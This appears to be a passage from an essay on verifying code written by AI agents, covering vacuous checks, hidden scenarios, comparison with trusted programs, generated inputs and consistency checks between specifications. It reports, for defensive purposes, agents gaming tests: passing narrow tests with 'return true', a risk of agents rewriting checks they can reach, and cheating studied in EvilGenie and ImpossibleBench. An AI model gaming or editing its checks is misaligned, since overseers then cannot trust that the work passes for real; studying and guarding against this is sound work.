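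Ordinary checks on an agent's work can be vacuous too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, all of which had passed review. Some accepted the work even if the agent deleted the file they were meant to examine. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations in the same style as those on its approved list, so it missed an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

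A vacuity check cannot detect a specification that constrains the code too weakly. "The price is never more than the order total" would pass every check described here because it excludes some programs.

### Scenarios the agent never sees

A team that uses held-out tests has to write them, keep the agent from accessing them, and make sure they require nothing the specification leaves out. In EvilGenie, a model judge detected cheating better than held-out tests did. Moving harder tests into the visible suite helped on only some of SpecBench's tasks.

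*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), by StrongDM co-founder Justin McCarthy, describes the access-management software company's development process, which is built around hidden checks. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code. Its agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with "return true", so the team turned to scenarios, stories about a user completing a task from start to finish. The team often stores these outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

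To run these scenarios, StrongDM built imitations of six services its software works with, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' usage limits. The suggested minimum spending on model usage is $1,000 a day for each engineer. Willison compares the scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which is also effective and costly.

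McCarthy gives no defect rates, so it's hard to know how many faults get through. The imitations could contain the same misunderstandings as the code, as the Finix emulator did. The agents also revise their work based on the scenario verdicts, so over many rounds they could adapt to them without reading the scenarios. A team that wanted an independent measure would have to keep some scenarios for a single final run.

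People still exercise judgement in this process before the code exists. According to StrongDM, they define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes their remaining work as designing specifications, curating scenarios and watching the scores.

### Comparison with a trusted program

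If a trusted program already does the job, a tool can run it and the new code on the same inputs and report any differences, as Carlini's agents did with GCC. This method needs no written specification, but it misses errors that both programs share and differences that the chosen inputs don't trigger. Mei and Douglas use a numerical library this way to calculate both sides of a formula at sample points. This easily catches a wrong sign but can miss a formula that fails only at one isolated point.

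The previous version of a program can serve as the reference for the next, but some differences between them are intended. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta looks for the unintended ones. A model reads a proposed change, infers its purpose and lists mistakes the change could introduce. It then builds those mistakes into copies of the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the copies. If one of these tests also fails on the proposed change, the change may contain the predicted mistake.

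This produced at least one such failure for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% when the system treated each change as a bug without considering its purpose. Automatic filters then cut human review by about 70%. Because the tests could show only that behaviour had changed, in September and October 2025 the team sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the change was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

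If there is no existing program to compare against, a developer can write a simple, slow one to serve as the specification, as de Moura recommends in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. For sorting, this program could repeatedly take the smallest remaining number and add it to the output. Given [3, 1, 3], it returns [1, 3, 3], so comparing outputs would reject all four wrong programs. If nobody can prove that a faster version always agrees with the simple one, a tool can at least compare the two on many inputs.

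A slow program used in this way can't be a weak specification, because it allows exactly one output for each input. It may be too strict if several outputs would do, as when a route planner can choose between two equally short routes. It can also be wrong. Whoever writes it could easily give the discount only above €100 when exactly €100 should also qualify.

### Generated inputs

Property-based testing generates many inputs, so it works well for checking a program against either a rule or a trusted program. It takes little work beyond writing the rule and a generator, but random inputs can miss rare cases. If a tool tests the discount program on 1,000 orders, drawn at random from all totals between €0.00 and €999.99, the chance that none is exactly €100 is about 99%. A generator that concentrates on boundaries would do better, but someone has to specify that €100 is a boundary.

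A tool can also use the technique to search for faults in the specification itself. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes one that takes an input with a known right output and looks for a different output that the specification accepts. If the specification requires only that the output be ascending, the tool could soon find that [] passes for [3, 1, 3]. It then reports the example to the model, which revises the specification. The search relies on each input having only one right output, and it can miss wrong outputs that the specification accepts.

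### Consistency between prose, specification and code

When no trusted program or answer exists, a tool can still check whether different descriptions of a program agree. Clover, an early example, compares code, a formal specification and a prose description. In one check, a model rebuilds one of these from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. Any disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but the descriptions may agree only because they share an error.

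*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly voting can fail. The task was to find the last position at which a list's value falls below the previous one, or return −1 if there is none. A model wrote a correct specification in five of 30 attempts. Eight attempts made the same mistake of always permitting −1, so choosing the most common answer would have selected a specification that a program could satisfy by always returning −1.

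One remedy is to have the model write the specification in two artificial notations. Both can express the requirement, but they divide it into different pieces, so the model can't simply translate one version into the other. The tool accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Of the accepted specifications, those that allowed the reference answers rejected 98.6% of buggy programs on one set of programming exercises and 96.2% on another. The best alternative rejected 92.8% and 78.3%.

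The extra work includes generating several draft specifications and building the notations for each task. A disagreement between the two versions can also reveal an ambiguous request, as it did in one of Dai and colleagues' case studies. But if the model misreads the request the same way both times, the versions will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

### Who writes the checks

Hiding the code from test authors doesn't always help. In *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, the only test author to detect the harder of two restored bugs could read the source code and had one-line acceptance criteria. All the test authors were prompted to keep their tests true to the requirement if the product behaved differently. Two with detailed specifications missed the bug, partly because those specifications called for checking an output that the bug didn't affect. Working in separate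 sessions didn't prevent this, since both relied on the same document. Each combination ran only once per requirement, so this is a useful example rather than a reason to show every test author the code.

Writing the checks separately also achieves little if the coding agent can edit them. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't let the agent change its checks, much as read-only tests prevented editing in ImpossibleBench. They acknowledge that this doesn't make errors in the code and checks independent. When a task needs a model's judgement, they require the work to pass both a model judge and a fixed check. The judge therefore can't let through work that fails the fixed check, though it may reject correct work that passes it.

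A person doesn't have to write every check. The single example "[3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3, 3]" rejects all four wrong sorting programs, whereas the rule "ascending, same length" rejects only three. The example takes a minute to write, and adding a rule can catch a program that has merely stored that answer. Fakhoury and colleagues found that approving examples suggested by a model can help too. The difficult part is choosing cases where a plausible mistake would change the result.

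### Deciding which programs are wrong

The discount program, which wrongly charges €100 for an order of exactly €100, shows what happens when nobody supplies an answer from outside. The table shows which checks would reveal a fault in each of three specifications a model might write for the program.

| Check | Vacuous: no requirement on the price | Weak: never more than the order total | Implementation-led: 10% off only above €100 |
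|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the program satisfies the specification | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vacuity check | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Mutants of the program | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| The shop's answer: a €100 order costs €90, not €100 | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Mutation testing would even give the implementation-led specification credit for rejecting the correct program. One mutant changes ">" to "≥", which happens to produce that program, and the tool counts its rejection as a success. More mutants wouldn't help, because the tool counts any program that behaves differently from the existing one as wrong.

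The missing information can come from the shop's advertisement or, for other software, from a published format or an older program. For new software, the user may be the only source, but tools can still make the user's work easier. If one draft specification says "above €100" and another says "€100 or more", a tool can use a solver to find that they differ only at exactly €100, then ask the owner what an order of that amount should cost. If she has never decided, she will have to decide then.
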